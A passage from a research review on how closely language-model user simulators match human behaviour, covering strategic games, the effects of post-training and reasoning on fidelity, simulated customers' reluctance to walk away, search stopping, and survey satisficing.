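Two other recent studies suggest that simulation quality levels off as models grow more capable. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a language model rated how human the simulated replies looked, from 1 to 7. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B scored little higher than Qwen3-8B, a far weaker model. Their replies tended to be long and full of qualifications, like an assistant's.

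*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) covers a task closer to Su and colleagues' lists of missing facts. Models wrote descriptions of users and were scored on how faithful the simulations based on those descriptions were. Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters scored 3.41, 3.72, 3.79 and 3.53. These scores form a small inverted U only if the 122-billion-parameter model counts as the largest, and it may not, because it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each word. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison without special training, scored highest of the five, at 3.90. Special training had a much larger effect than any of these differences between models, raising the smallest model's score from 3.41 to as much as 4.95.

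### Strategic games

In a beauty contest, a game often used to study reasoning, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose 33. Someone who expects others to reason that way should choose 22, and so on down to 0. Everyone would choose 0 if all players were perfectly rational and knew that the others were too. People's first guesses average about 37.

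*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) compared people with leading models in this kind of game. The models guessed about 18, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). They reasoned further than people did, but 18 is too low to be a good guess against people. If the others average 37, the best guess is about 25. A model that predicted its opponents accurately and played to win would have guessed higher, so the error looks like the one in Liu and colleagues' study of gambles, where models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did.

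This comparison shows an overshoot, but not how it changes with capability, because it includes no weaker models. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, which keeps the developer and model family constant. Guesses fell as size increased, except at 3 billion and 32 billion. The reported p-value of 0.042 excludes those two sizes. It is the 1 in 24 chance that guesses from the other four would be in that order at random, and it does not account for the decision to remove the exceptions.

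The exceptions are large. The 3-billion-parameter model's guess was about 1 in a heavily compressed version, 45 in a less compressed one and 39 without compression. The largest Qwen model guessed 44.44 at every temperature setting. That equals 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, so its calculation may have started from the highest possible number instead of from 50. Its guess was above the human average, while those of the leading models in Alekseenko and colleagues' study were below it. A model between them in capability might match people, but comparing different models across two studies cannot establish that human likeness peaks there.

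Teo's other game gives more detailed evidence. In every round, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor loses 0.6. A purely selfish player contributes nothing. People usually contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

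Average contributions rose slightly over the ten rounds for models of every size. Teo compared models with people by measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of their contributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Parameters | Distance from people | Change in contribution per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.41 | +0.24 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.49 | +0.13 |
| 3 billion | 0.45 | +0.19 |
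| 7 billion | 0.52 | +0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.43 | +0.16 |
| 32 billion | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| People | 0 | −0.91 |

The smallest and largest models are the closest to people, the reverse of an inverted U, although the differences are modest. The largest model also responded to other players in the most human way. When told that the others had contributed one token more on average, it contributed between 0.47 and 0.70 more, depending on the temperature, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model added at most 0.23. Even the largest model in this family, however, did not reproduce the human decline in contributions over time.

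*Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested a wider range of models, 25 in 38 games, and the type of game mattered more. In competitive games, models from different developers all played close to the theoretical solution. In cooperative games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Differences between developers accounted for more of this variation than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. The argument from looser limits fits the competitive games, but capability alone would predict cooperation poorly.

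The instructions can also make a model look less human than it can be. Huang and colleagues treat predicting a participant and making one's own strategic decision as separate tasks. A model trying to win a beauty contest is making its own decision, so it may still be able to predict a human guess even if its own guess is near zero.

### Why prediction looks better than acting

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both main studies tested, gives the clearest comparison. It scored best of the 45 models on SimBench, where it estimated how people would answer, but ranked 28th of 31 on the User-Sim Index, where it played a customer. The studies' results therefore cannot differ only because they tested different models.

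One reason is that a prediction has a right answer. A model that has learned more facts should better estimate the share of Canadians who trust their neighbours, for example. Fixed-question fidelity is therefore partly a measure of capability, as its correlation with MMLU-Pro suggests. But knowing more does not make a model briefer, vaguer or less patient when it writes a customer's next message, which has no single right answer.

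Stating percentages is also easier than acting as individual users, because a model can describe a divided population in one reply. A simulator has to produce that variety across many separate conversations, which GPT-4o failed to do in Jang and colleagues' test.

Errors also have more chances to affect the outcome in a conversation, because each message affects what the agent does next, whereas a SimBench question ends after one answer. In the air purifier task, the person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three, so most of the person's conversation had no counterpart in the simulation.

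But the same problem can affect predictions too. In Liu and colleagues' study, stronger models predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payout much more often than people actually did. Predictions seem to improve more reliably where a model was trained on a lot of text about what people think than where it can work out what they ought to do.

Scores in Phan and colleagues' study suggest that leading models are better at matching a customer's persona than at exchanging information and pacing a conversation as people do. On a benchmark that compares simulated conversations with human ones, GPT-5.5 scored 99.3 for matching the persona. Claude Opus 5, the best of the leading models overall, scored only 69.5 for how it exchanged information and 72.5 for pacing. MIMESIS, with just 9 billion parameters, scored about 91 on both.

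## Is the cause capability, post-training or extra reasoning?

On present evidence, the main cause is post-training. Models trained to be assistants usually match people's behaviour less well than the base models they came from, while base models have kept improving. Extra reasoning pushes choices between gambles past the human level, but it brings models closer to people on at least one other task.

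Comparing released models can't settle the question because the possible causes tend to change together. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, for example, OpenAI changed the base model and the post-training, and added a reasoning mode. It is more informative to compare matched pairs, each made up of a base model and the same model after post-training, because both have the same size and started from the same training text.

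### What post-training costs

Binz and colleagues compared matched pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments that range from gambles and economic games to memory tests and word puzzles. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response.

In almost every pair, the base model gave people's actual responses a higher probability than the post-trained model did. Binz and colleagues express the loss as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average loss was 0.11 for instruction-tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training to handle images, which are all small effects. With a d of 0.14 and normally distributed scores, a random participant's score under the reasoning model would be worse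 than another's under the base model about 54% of the time. But some participants are much harder to predict than others, which increases the standard deviation, so even a consistent loss can produce a small d.

The loss has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became more human-like over the same generations.

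Post-training might lower scores only by making models overconfident. As in the word-recognition example, a model that gives its top answers 99% probability can score worse than one that gives the same answers 80%. But if overconfidence were the whole problem, accuracy (how often the model's top answer is the one the person gave) would not fall.

Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell on the experiments with a fixed set of choices. Post-training therefore changes which response a model favours, as well as how strongly it favours it. The check doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each change.

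The loss appeared in every area of psychology that Binz and colleagues examined and was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The result for reasoning fits the argument from looser limits, since people use shortcuts and reasoning training rewards correct answers. The result for psycholinguistics fits less well, because some of its tasks, such as saying the first word that comes to mind, have no best answer for a stronger model to find. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well there because they are models of human language, and that post-training gives them a different goal.

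Binz and colleagues found that describing the participant did not help models predict individual responses. Adding details such as age, education and clinical diagnoses had little effect (between −0.02 and 0.02) for both base and instruction-tuned models.

### Games with a history

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 matched pairs on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to get a buyer to purchase it. In the negotiation game, the players negotiate a price, and either side can leave for another partner. The remaining decisions come from the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each played ten times in a row.

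Shapira and colleagues gave the models the rules and the history so far and recorded the probability they assigned to each possible decision, rather than having them play. The better model in a pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions. The table also includes two kinds of one-off decision.

| Setting | Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
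|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **10,050** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot games | about 93,000 | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | about 30,000 | 28 | 62 |

The 213 to 22 result is less certain than it looks, because the comparisons are not independent. The same pair of models can count once for each type of game, and 97 of the 235 comparisons involve Qwen models. But base models won the majority in each of the seven largest families. When both models in a pair received the same prompt format, base models still won about five times as often as they lost. This held for both plain text and the chat format, which only the post-trained model had learned.

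The result reverses in the last two rows. Post-trained models were better than base models at predicting lottery choices and one-shot games of all 12 types. They also did better in the first round of the multi-round games. In bargaining, they won that round by 61 to 32, but base models won by 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models what people approve of, which is a good guide to simple decisions and a poor one once players start to bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. They support this with a formula for the effect of a common form of reinforcement learning on a model:

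π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability of response x, r(x) is the reward for that response, and β controls how close the model stays to its original behaviour during training. The new probability, π*(x), is larger for responses that earn more reward.

Suppose that people who have just been cheated retaliate 60% of the time, and a base model predicts this exactly. If the reward for cooperating is 1 higher than the reward for retaliating and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4. The trained model predicts retaliation 17% of the time, so its error rises from zero to 43 percentage points.

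The same training can also make predictions more accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of people cooperate in the first round and the base model predicts 60%. After training, it predicts 92%, so the error falls from 20 points to 12. A single shift towards approved behaviour could therefore explain both the losses and the gains in accuracy. However, the direct evidence of a shift towards norms comes from the one-shot games, where post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution. The explanation is plausible for the multi-round games but less well tested there.

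### Can satisficing explain the same results?

If a strong simulator differs from people because it acts within its own looser limits, asking it what a person would do should make it act more like one, provided it has learned how people behave. Shapira and colleagues tried this in the bargaining and negotiation games. Base models won 101 to 5 with the usual prompt and 105 to 3 with an instruction to predict what a human would do. Telling the models to be selfish, emotional or naive made little difference either.

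In these counts, the instruction did not close the gap between base and post-trained models. It may still have brought the post-trained models closer to people, since the base models received the same instruction and may have improved as well. Liu and colleagues' experiments with gambles also suggest that post-trained models have a mistaken theory of people, in which case the satisficing account could still be right.

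The reversal is a more serious problem for the account. Looser limits should reduce human likeness most in one-shot games and lotteries, because a model can often calculate the best choice in them. Yet post-training increased human likeness on these tasks.

Post-training probably moved the models closer to people in the one-shot games because their choices still matched the game-theoretic solution less closely than people's did. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with that solution, compared with an average of 0.28 for base models and 0.41 for post-trained ones. Moving towards the solution therefore also moved the models towards people, as one would expect on the rising side of an inverted U. These open models gave a probability immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so a stronger model that reasons first might go past the human level.

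Post-training and looser limits are also not entirely separate causes. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, so it may be how a model loses human-like limits. But this would explain only part of the evidence, because instruction-tuning also makes models less human-like, and post-training does so even in tasks with no correct answer.

### How two trends can produce an inverted U

Suppose base models become more human-like with each generation, but by less each time, while the loss of fidelity from post-training grows. A released model's fidelity is its base model's fidelity minus that loss.

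| Generation | Base model's fidelity | Loss from post-training | Released model's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 58 | 3 | 55 |
| 3 | 64 | 7 | 57 |
| 4 | 68 | 13 | 55 |
| 5 | 70 | 20 | 50 |

The released models' fidelity rises until the third generation, then falls because the base model gains 4 points while the loss grows by 6. The example doesn't depend on how people search or when they stop. A researcher who tested only the released models might blame capability, but fidelity would have risen from 43 to 63 if the loss had stayed at 7 points throughout.

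Binz and colleagues found that base models improved and that the loss grew, but these results do not establish that released models became less human-like. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, for example, the loss grew by 0.09. If the base models improved by more than that in the same units, the released models still became more human-like, though by less than the base models did.

Post-training may also reduce fidelity more in more capable models. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining game, the base model's correlation typically exceeded its post-trained version's by 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and by 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. Larger models may learn the assistant's role more thoroughly. If so, greater capability could reduce fidelity, but only in post-trained models.

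One could separate the effects of capability and post-training by giving the same post-training to base models of increasing capability, then giving different amounts of post-training to a single base model. If the simulators became less human in the first experiment, that would mean capability matters, even if it works through post-training. A decline only in the second would mean that post-training is enough to make them less human without any change in the base model.

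### Why SimBench favours post-trained models

SimBench seems to contradict all this. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B was the most human-like model in Binz and colleagues' study, but it scored 13.3 in Hu and colleagues' tests, while the post-trained version scored 27.6. The scores for Qwen2.5-32B were 12.3 and 23.8. Above 10 billion parameters, post-trained models generally scored higher than base models, although the base models in the Olmo family still led at 13 billion.

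Part of the explanation is that the two studies obtained answers differently. SimBench scored post-trained models on the percentages they stated and base models on the probabilities they assigned to each answer letter, because post-trained models did much worse when scored on letter probabilities. It therefore compares post-trained models' descriptions of a population with base models' own distributions of answers.

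Binz and colleagues tested both kinds of model with the same method, which was closer to acting as the user. Each model had to continue a participant's transcript, so sampling from its probabilities would produce a simulated participant. The transcript also includes the participant's earlier responses, which give a base model a pattern to follow. A SimBench question comes with only a short description of the group, and a base model has more trouble working out what such a prompt requires.

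Grief-Albert and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they gave both tasks to both kinds of model, using 59 survey questions about the economy. In the acting task, models answered in their own words, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The table shows the total variation distance from people's answers. Lower is better, and an even split would score 0.271.

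| Model pair | Acting: base | Acting: post-trained | Predicting: base | Predicting: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model was better at acting in all three pairs, and the post-trained model was better at predicting in two. So post-training can make a model better at predicting people and worse at acting like them. On SimBench's scale, the gains in prediction for Qwen3 and the larger Olmo model would be about 8 and 14 points. The two Qwen2.5 models in SimBench gained 14 and 11. Post-training can therefore improve prediction even when the base and post-trained models answer in the same way.

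However, the base models were not good actors either. By this measure, Qwen3 and the smaller Olmo model were only slightly better than an even split, and the larger Olmo model was slightly worse than one. The larger Olmo model's worse result might mean that acting gets worse with size even without post-training, but two models from one family are very weak evidence. The base models did clearly beat an even split on Wasserstein distance, which penalizes near misses less than large errors.

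Grief-Albert and colleagues think a post-trained model imitates people less well because it is still an assistant playing someone else. The post-trained model's replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base model's, measured by shared word pairs, even at a high temperature. It also exaggerated differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

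*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a base model as a mixture of many human voices, which post-training replaces with one. It attributes four common faults of simulated people to post-training: too little variety, bias, a tendency to flatter, and behaviour that seems alien. Post-training is probably not the only source of the bias, since base models learn from text written by an unrepresentative sample of people.

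Even on SimBench, post-training has one harmful effect. Hu and colleagues estimated that it raised scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, but lowered them by 1.7 points by making the models' answers less varied, which matters most on divisive questions.

### Does reasoning before answering make models less human?

Hu and colleagues found that turning on a model's reasoning mode barely changed its SimBench scores. But Liu and colleagues found that written reasoning made models choose the gamble with the higher average payout far more often.

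*Sparks of Rationality* supports Liu and colleagues' result. Across several model families, reasoning made choices more consistent with four basic rules of rational choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The more detailed experiments mostly used Qwen3-4B, a small model, with reasoning on. When it chose between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout exceeded that sum. People tend to distort stated probabilities and dislike losses more than they like equal gains, but the model did little of either.

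Qwen3-4B has only 4 billion parameters, so a model evidently doesn't need to be large to calculate more consistently than people do. Size is therefore a poor explanation for the overshoot in gambles. If leading models overshoot more often than older ones, one reason may be that they are more likely to reason before they answer.

But reasoning did not make Qwen3-4B an ideal optimiser. It would sell an object for less than it would pay for it, whereas people usually do the reverse. It also needed less compensation for a longer wait than for a shorter one, although a model twice its size did not make this mistake. Looser cognitive limits can't explain these errors, which are neither humanlike nor in the model's own interest. The suggested explanation for the low selling prices is that post-training made the model too helpful to hold out for more money.

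#### Negotiations that never end in agreement

Andric studied reasoning in a longer interaction. Five simulated parties, one of them a public authority, negotiate over a regulation for up to 15 turns. On each turn, one party supports the proposal, opposes it, offers a concession or counter-proposal, or leaves. If they don't agree in time, the authority decides.

Models from three families failed to reach agreement in all 135 runs with reasoning on and all 135 runs with it off, so reasoning is not the cause of these failures. Including a fourth family that has no reasoning mode, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement.

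Extra reasoning did change how the failures looked. In a scenario about electricity cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened its position in 14 of 15 runs but never followed the same path twice, so a tester who checked only for variety would have approved it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn.

Andric also wrote simple programs to play the same game. One that became more willing to concede as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. A satisficer, which gave its support once it had seen three to five conciliatory moves from others, reached agreement in 7 of 15. Negotiators who follow simple rules can therefore reach agreement, but these runs don't show that people would behave like either program, because Andric had no human participants in the same negotiations. For comparison, real US negotiations of this type reach full consensus about a third of the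 time.

The scenarios assign no payoffs, so nobody can say which strategy was optimal or whether the models were optimising by holding out for the best deal. The models behaved very differently when they kept private notes on each side's concessions and the issues still open, reaching agreement in 141 of 180 runs. When Andric instead gave one of the models a ready-made summary of the concessions, it still never agreed. The models' difficulty may therefore lie in using the history of a negotiation. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that post-trained models predict people worse than base models do once a game has a history.

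#### A task on which reasoning helps

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*. Their task has four buttons, and pressing one shows either red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the one that shows red most often. People found it in about 61% of games, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as people.

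Players can lose accuracy by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. Guiomar and colleagues measured each loss against a near-optimal player. The table shows the average losses for eight models with extended reasoning. The figures for the same models with less or no reasoning come from adding the average improvement back to those losses.

| | People | Models, less or no reasoning | Models, extended reasoning |
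|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from choice of buttons | 1.5 points | 8.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Loss from wrong conclusions | 5.8 points | 13.8 points | 2.9 points |

Reasoning brought the LLMs closer to people on both measures. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of the decision process to each player, and reasoning usually moved the LLMs' settings towards the human ones. For example, the LLMs kept better track of all the evidence they had seen.

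But the second row also shows an overshoot. With more reasoning, the models went from drawing conclusions 8 points worse than people to about 3 points better. At some amount of reasoning in between, their average loss would have equalled the human one. The argument from looser limits implies this kind of peak in human-likeness, although here it depends on reasoning at the time of answering rather than on the model's capability. The fall after the peak would be modest in this task, because even a model that drew perfect conclusions would be only 5.8 points from people, closer than the models were with less reasoning.

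People and reasoning models can therefore find the right button equally often in different ways. People choose more informative buttons than the models do but sometimes misread the results, which the models interpret better. A simulator with a human-like success rate could still misrepresent how people gather information. The task also provides little evidence about satisficing, because the game sets the number of rounds and the player never chooses when to stop.

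*Reason to Play* (2026) also found that leading reasoning models account well for how people learn games, and that the models' internal activity resembles activity in players' brains. However, further tests indicated that this resemblance came from how the models represented the state of the game, not from their planning or reasoning.

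## Do simulated users stop and settle as people do?

Simulated users mostly do not stop and settle as people do. They tend to stay in conversations that real users leave, and simulated shoppers buy more often than real ones. But the studies that compare several models show no consistent trend with capability, and none of them estimates how good an option must be before a simulator stops looking.

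### Customers who decide not to buy

The best evidence on walking away comes from a Chinese matchmaking service whose customers are parents acting for their adult children. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen analysed 2,790 conversations between these parents and the service's AI sales agent. Payment records show that 793 of the parents later paid. Chen cut off those conversations at the moment of payment so that later messages could not reveal the outcome.

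Chen took 374 of the conversations, about half of them with buyers, and paused each one 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages. At each point, a Claude model read the real conversation so far and a description of the parent, then wrote the parent's next message. A language model scored both the real and the simulated message as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4).

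Simulated messages were 0.40 steps closer to a purchase than real ones for parents who never paid, but only 0.09 steps closer for parents who paid. Among non-buyers, 13.5% of simulated messages were resisting, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% were considering, compared with 21.9%. For example, where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The share of messages that were deciding was 4.3% in both cases, so the simulation did not add purchases.

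| Point in the conversation | Non-buyers: simulated minus real | Buyers: simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| 60% | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| 90% | +0.50 | −0.20 |

The simulator matched buyers closely on average partly because it settled too readily early on and not readily enough near the end, and these errors offset each other.

Chen treats the difference between buyers and non-buyers as the main sign of failure, and attributes it to training that rewards models for being engaged and helpful. However, even a perfect simulator would probably show some difference. Suppose that, after identical conversations, half of parents are about to give up and half are about to pay. A simulator that resists half the time reproduces this population exactly. Yet it will look too keen next to the parents who gave up and too reluctant next to those who paid, because it has only their profiles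 and messages, not their intentions.

The average across both groups is therefore better evidence of a lean towards buying. It is about 0.31 steps when weighted by the shares of buyers and non-buyers in the full dataset. When Chen told the simulator that parents may be uninterested, stall or not answer, this weighted average fell to about 0.02, but the difference between the groups hardly changed (0.29, compared with 0.30). The prompt may have fixed the general lean and left a difference that comes partly from what the simulator could not know, although Chen concludes that prompting cannot fix the problem.

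Without that instruction, the simulator leaned most toward "considering" messages after sales pressure. Just after the agent made a pitch, 75.2% of simulated messages were "considering", compared with 45.3% of real ones. After a neutral question, the two shares were almost the same. A sales agent trained against this simulator would therefore learn to pitch too much.

These results suggest that simulated customers would stay longer than real ones, but they don't show how much longer. The simulator wrote one message at a time, and only at points where the real parent had replied, so the comparison leaves out the moments when parents stopped replying. Chen also did not compare weaker models with stronger ones. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced a similar difference between buyers and non-buyers (0.33), which shows only that the result is not specific to one developer.

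### Searchers who stop reading

Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026), in *Generative Agents Navigating Digital Libraries*, tested a simulated library user built on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model is old because they first presented the work in 2024. The simulator has a profile of a reader's interests and habits. After each search, it assesses the simulated reader's satisfaction or frustration and decides whether to search again. Zerhoudi and Granitzer compared its decisions with real search sessions and with two simulators without a language model.

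| Stopping method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed satisfaction and frustration points | 71.6% | 65.8% | 52.1% | 58.1% |
| Statistical model trained on search logs | 81.4% | 70.1% | 40.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo simulator | 84.1% | 82.9% | 39.9% | 53.9% |

If precision and recall here are calculated for stops, recall divided by precision is the number of simulated stops for each real one. For GPT-3.5 Turbo this is 0.48, so it stopped about half as often as people did. This suggests that it would search for longer, but Zerhoudi and Granitzer do not compare the lengths of whole sessions.

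The simplest method had the best F1. In it, a searcher stops after finding enough useful results or seeing too many useless ones. This is close to Simon's account, with an aspiration level and a limit on patience. By the same calculation, the method stopped 0.79 times for each real stop.

### Shoppers who leave the site

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 real Amazon shopping sessions, with 230,965 actions by 3,526 users. At each step, a model received the text of the current page and everything the shopper had done so far, then predicted the shopper's next action, which could be clicking something, typing a search or closing the window. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the exact button or search words.

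The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, matched 11.86% of human actions. This is a very strict test, since a shopper might reasonably have clicked any of several products. The last action of each session is more informative about stopping, because it was always either buying something or closing the window. The table shows F1 scores for predicting this last action.

| Family | F1 for the final action (%) |
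|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B 3.1, 3B 8.6, 8B 10.9, 70B 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B 7.9, 3B 10.9, 7B 11.9, largest 12.0 |
| Claude | 3 Sonnet 17.4, 3 Opus 15.1, 3.5 Haiku 14.8, 3.5 Sonnet 15.9, 3.5 Sonnet v2 18.5, 3.7 Sonnet 12.8 |
| DeepSeek | R1 20.0 |

All these scores are poor. Only 13.9% of sessions ended in a purchase. If F1 measures how well a model identifies purchases, and the test sessions had the same purchase rate, a program that always predicted a purchase would score 24%.

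Scores rose with size in the Llama family and levelled off in the Qwen family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 3.5 Sonnet v2, and it also scored below 3.5 Sonnet on Zhou and colleagues' index of simulated customers. The decline looks like the falling side of an inverted U, but it appears in only one model, and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, scored highest. On a second dataset of 692 sessions, GPT-4.1 scored highest (51.2%), and Qwen2.5-7B (41.1%) beat the much larger Llama-3.3-70B (34.2%).

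The simulated shoppers often carried on or bought something when the real shopper closed the window. They also settled too soon on search results, tending to stick with their first search, while real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average. For example, after searching for "disney gift", one person searched again for "disney gift card", while Claude clicked on a gift card in the results it already had.

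The models' readiness to buy is a problem for the argument from looser limits, which implies that a strong simulator should hold out for something better than a person would accept. Lu and colleagues suspect that models buy too readily because common tests of web agents reward completed purchases. Their prompt may also have contributed, since it asked the model to play someone "searching for a product to purchase". The models also saw no pictures, so they may have missed why a shopper rejected a product.

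Training on real sessions helped much more than using a larger model. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on shoppers' actions and written reasons for them, its F1 rose from 11.9% to 33.9%, and it became better at predicting when people would leave.

In a smaller study, *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, and then gave the same tasks to simulations of those people run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The simulated shoppers took a similar number of turns and usually made the same decision about whether to buy. But they often explored a wider range of products, and the person and their simulation chose the same product in only about 2% of pairs. The tasks told participants what to shop for, so the study provides little evidence about people who are only browsing.

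### Users who end a chat

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulators end chatbot conversations where real users ended them. They told ordinary models to produce an end marker once the user's goal was met. The F1 scores were 3.5% for two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, 15.3% for GPT-4o mini and 1.4% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B, which they trained on real users' messages, scored 63.5%.

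Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators. The two GPT models fit this claim, but the two Llama models scored the same despite their difference in size. The clearer result is that ordinary models rarely ended the conversation, so they went on too long.

Newer models end chats more often than older ones, but the rate does not rise consistently with capability. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small Qwen3.5-9B ended 91.1% of its chats, while the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 21.8% and two GPT-5.6 models ended 45.5% and 49.8%. These figures do not measure whether the simulators ended chats when a person would have.

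Developers may also train simulators not to give up. Gul and colleagues trained a simulator, UserLM-2.0, with a penalty for ending a chat before it had expressed every part of the user's goal. The penalty prevents the common fault of leaving out half the task, but it also discourages the simulator from leaving in frustration. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated patients talked to medical chatbots, and those who ended the conversation early mostly did so because they were satisfied.

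Not every model persists too much. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players fill fishing nets by collecting three kinds of sea animal. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck with a goal about as much as people did, while other models ranged from extremely low to extremely high persistence. Centaur, which its developers trained on human behaviour, switched goals unusually often.

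### Low-effort answers in surveys

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. To answer a question carefully, a person has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgement and choose the response that fits. Respondents who satisfice do these steps carelessly or skip some. They may pick the first acceptable option, agree with statements regardless of their content, give every item in a block the same rating (straight-lining), or choose "don't know" to avoid thinking. Krosnick argued that satisficing becomes more likely as questions get harder, and less likely as respondents' ability and motivation increase.

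Krosnick's theory links satisficing to ability more directly than Simon's does. If simulators answer with their own ability rather than that of the person they simulate, stronger models should give fewer low-effort answers, and tired or bored respondents should be the hardest to simulate.

Nobody appears to have compared how often simulated and real respondents straight-line, skip questions or choose "don't know". Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine other response habits. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models lack human-like response biases, including the tendency to agree. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that simulated respondents used a narrower range of the answer scale than people did. A respondent can use a narrow range without straight-lining, for example by alternating between 3 and 4.

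The same study found that simulated answers can be too orderly. Four of the seven indirect relationships between attitudes that were absent from the human data appeared in the models' pooled answers. Careless answering tends to blur relationships, so its absence from the simulated data could be part of the reason. But the models may also have learned from textbooks how these attitudes are supposed to be connected.

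A proper test would need to give the simulator a long questionnaire in a single session. If it answers each question in a separate request, the earlier questions can't cause anything like fatigue.

### Maximisers and satisficers

People also differ in how readily they settle. In 2002 the psychologist Barry Schwartz and his colleagues published a 13-item questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I never settle for second best." They called high scorers maximisers and low scorers satisficers. Maximisers tended to be less happy than satisficers and more prone to regret. In a later study of graduating students, maximisers found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher but felt worse about those jobs.

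Other psychologists have argued that the scale mixes high standards, a habit of looking at many alternatives, and difficulty in deciding. Someone with high standards who knows exactly what they want may stop searching quickly, so the score does not measure a person's aspiration level.

A simulator with one aspiration level cannot reproduce this variety, even if it gets the average right. Suppose again that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that half of people accept anything above 0.6 while the other half accept only offers above 0.95. The first group inspects 2.5 offers on average and the second inspects 20, so the overall average is 11.25. A simulator that accepts anything above 0.911 also inspects about 11.25 offers on average.

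| | People | Simulator with one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Offers inspected (average) | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Stop after the first offer | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Still looking after 40 offers | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The simulator produces too few simulated users at both extremes, so a shop that used it to test its assistant would underestimate how many customers take the first suggestion and how many are never satisfied.

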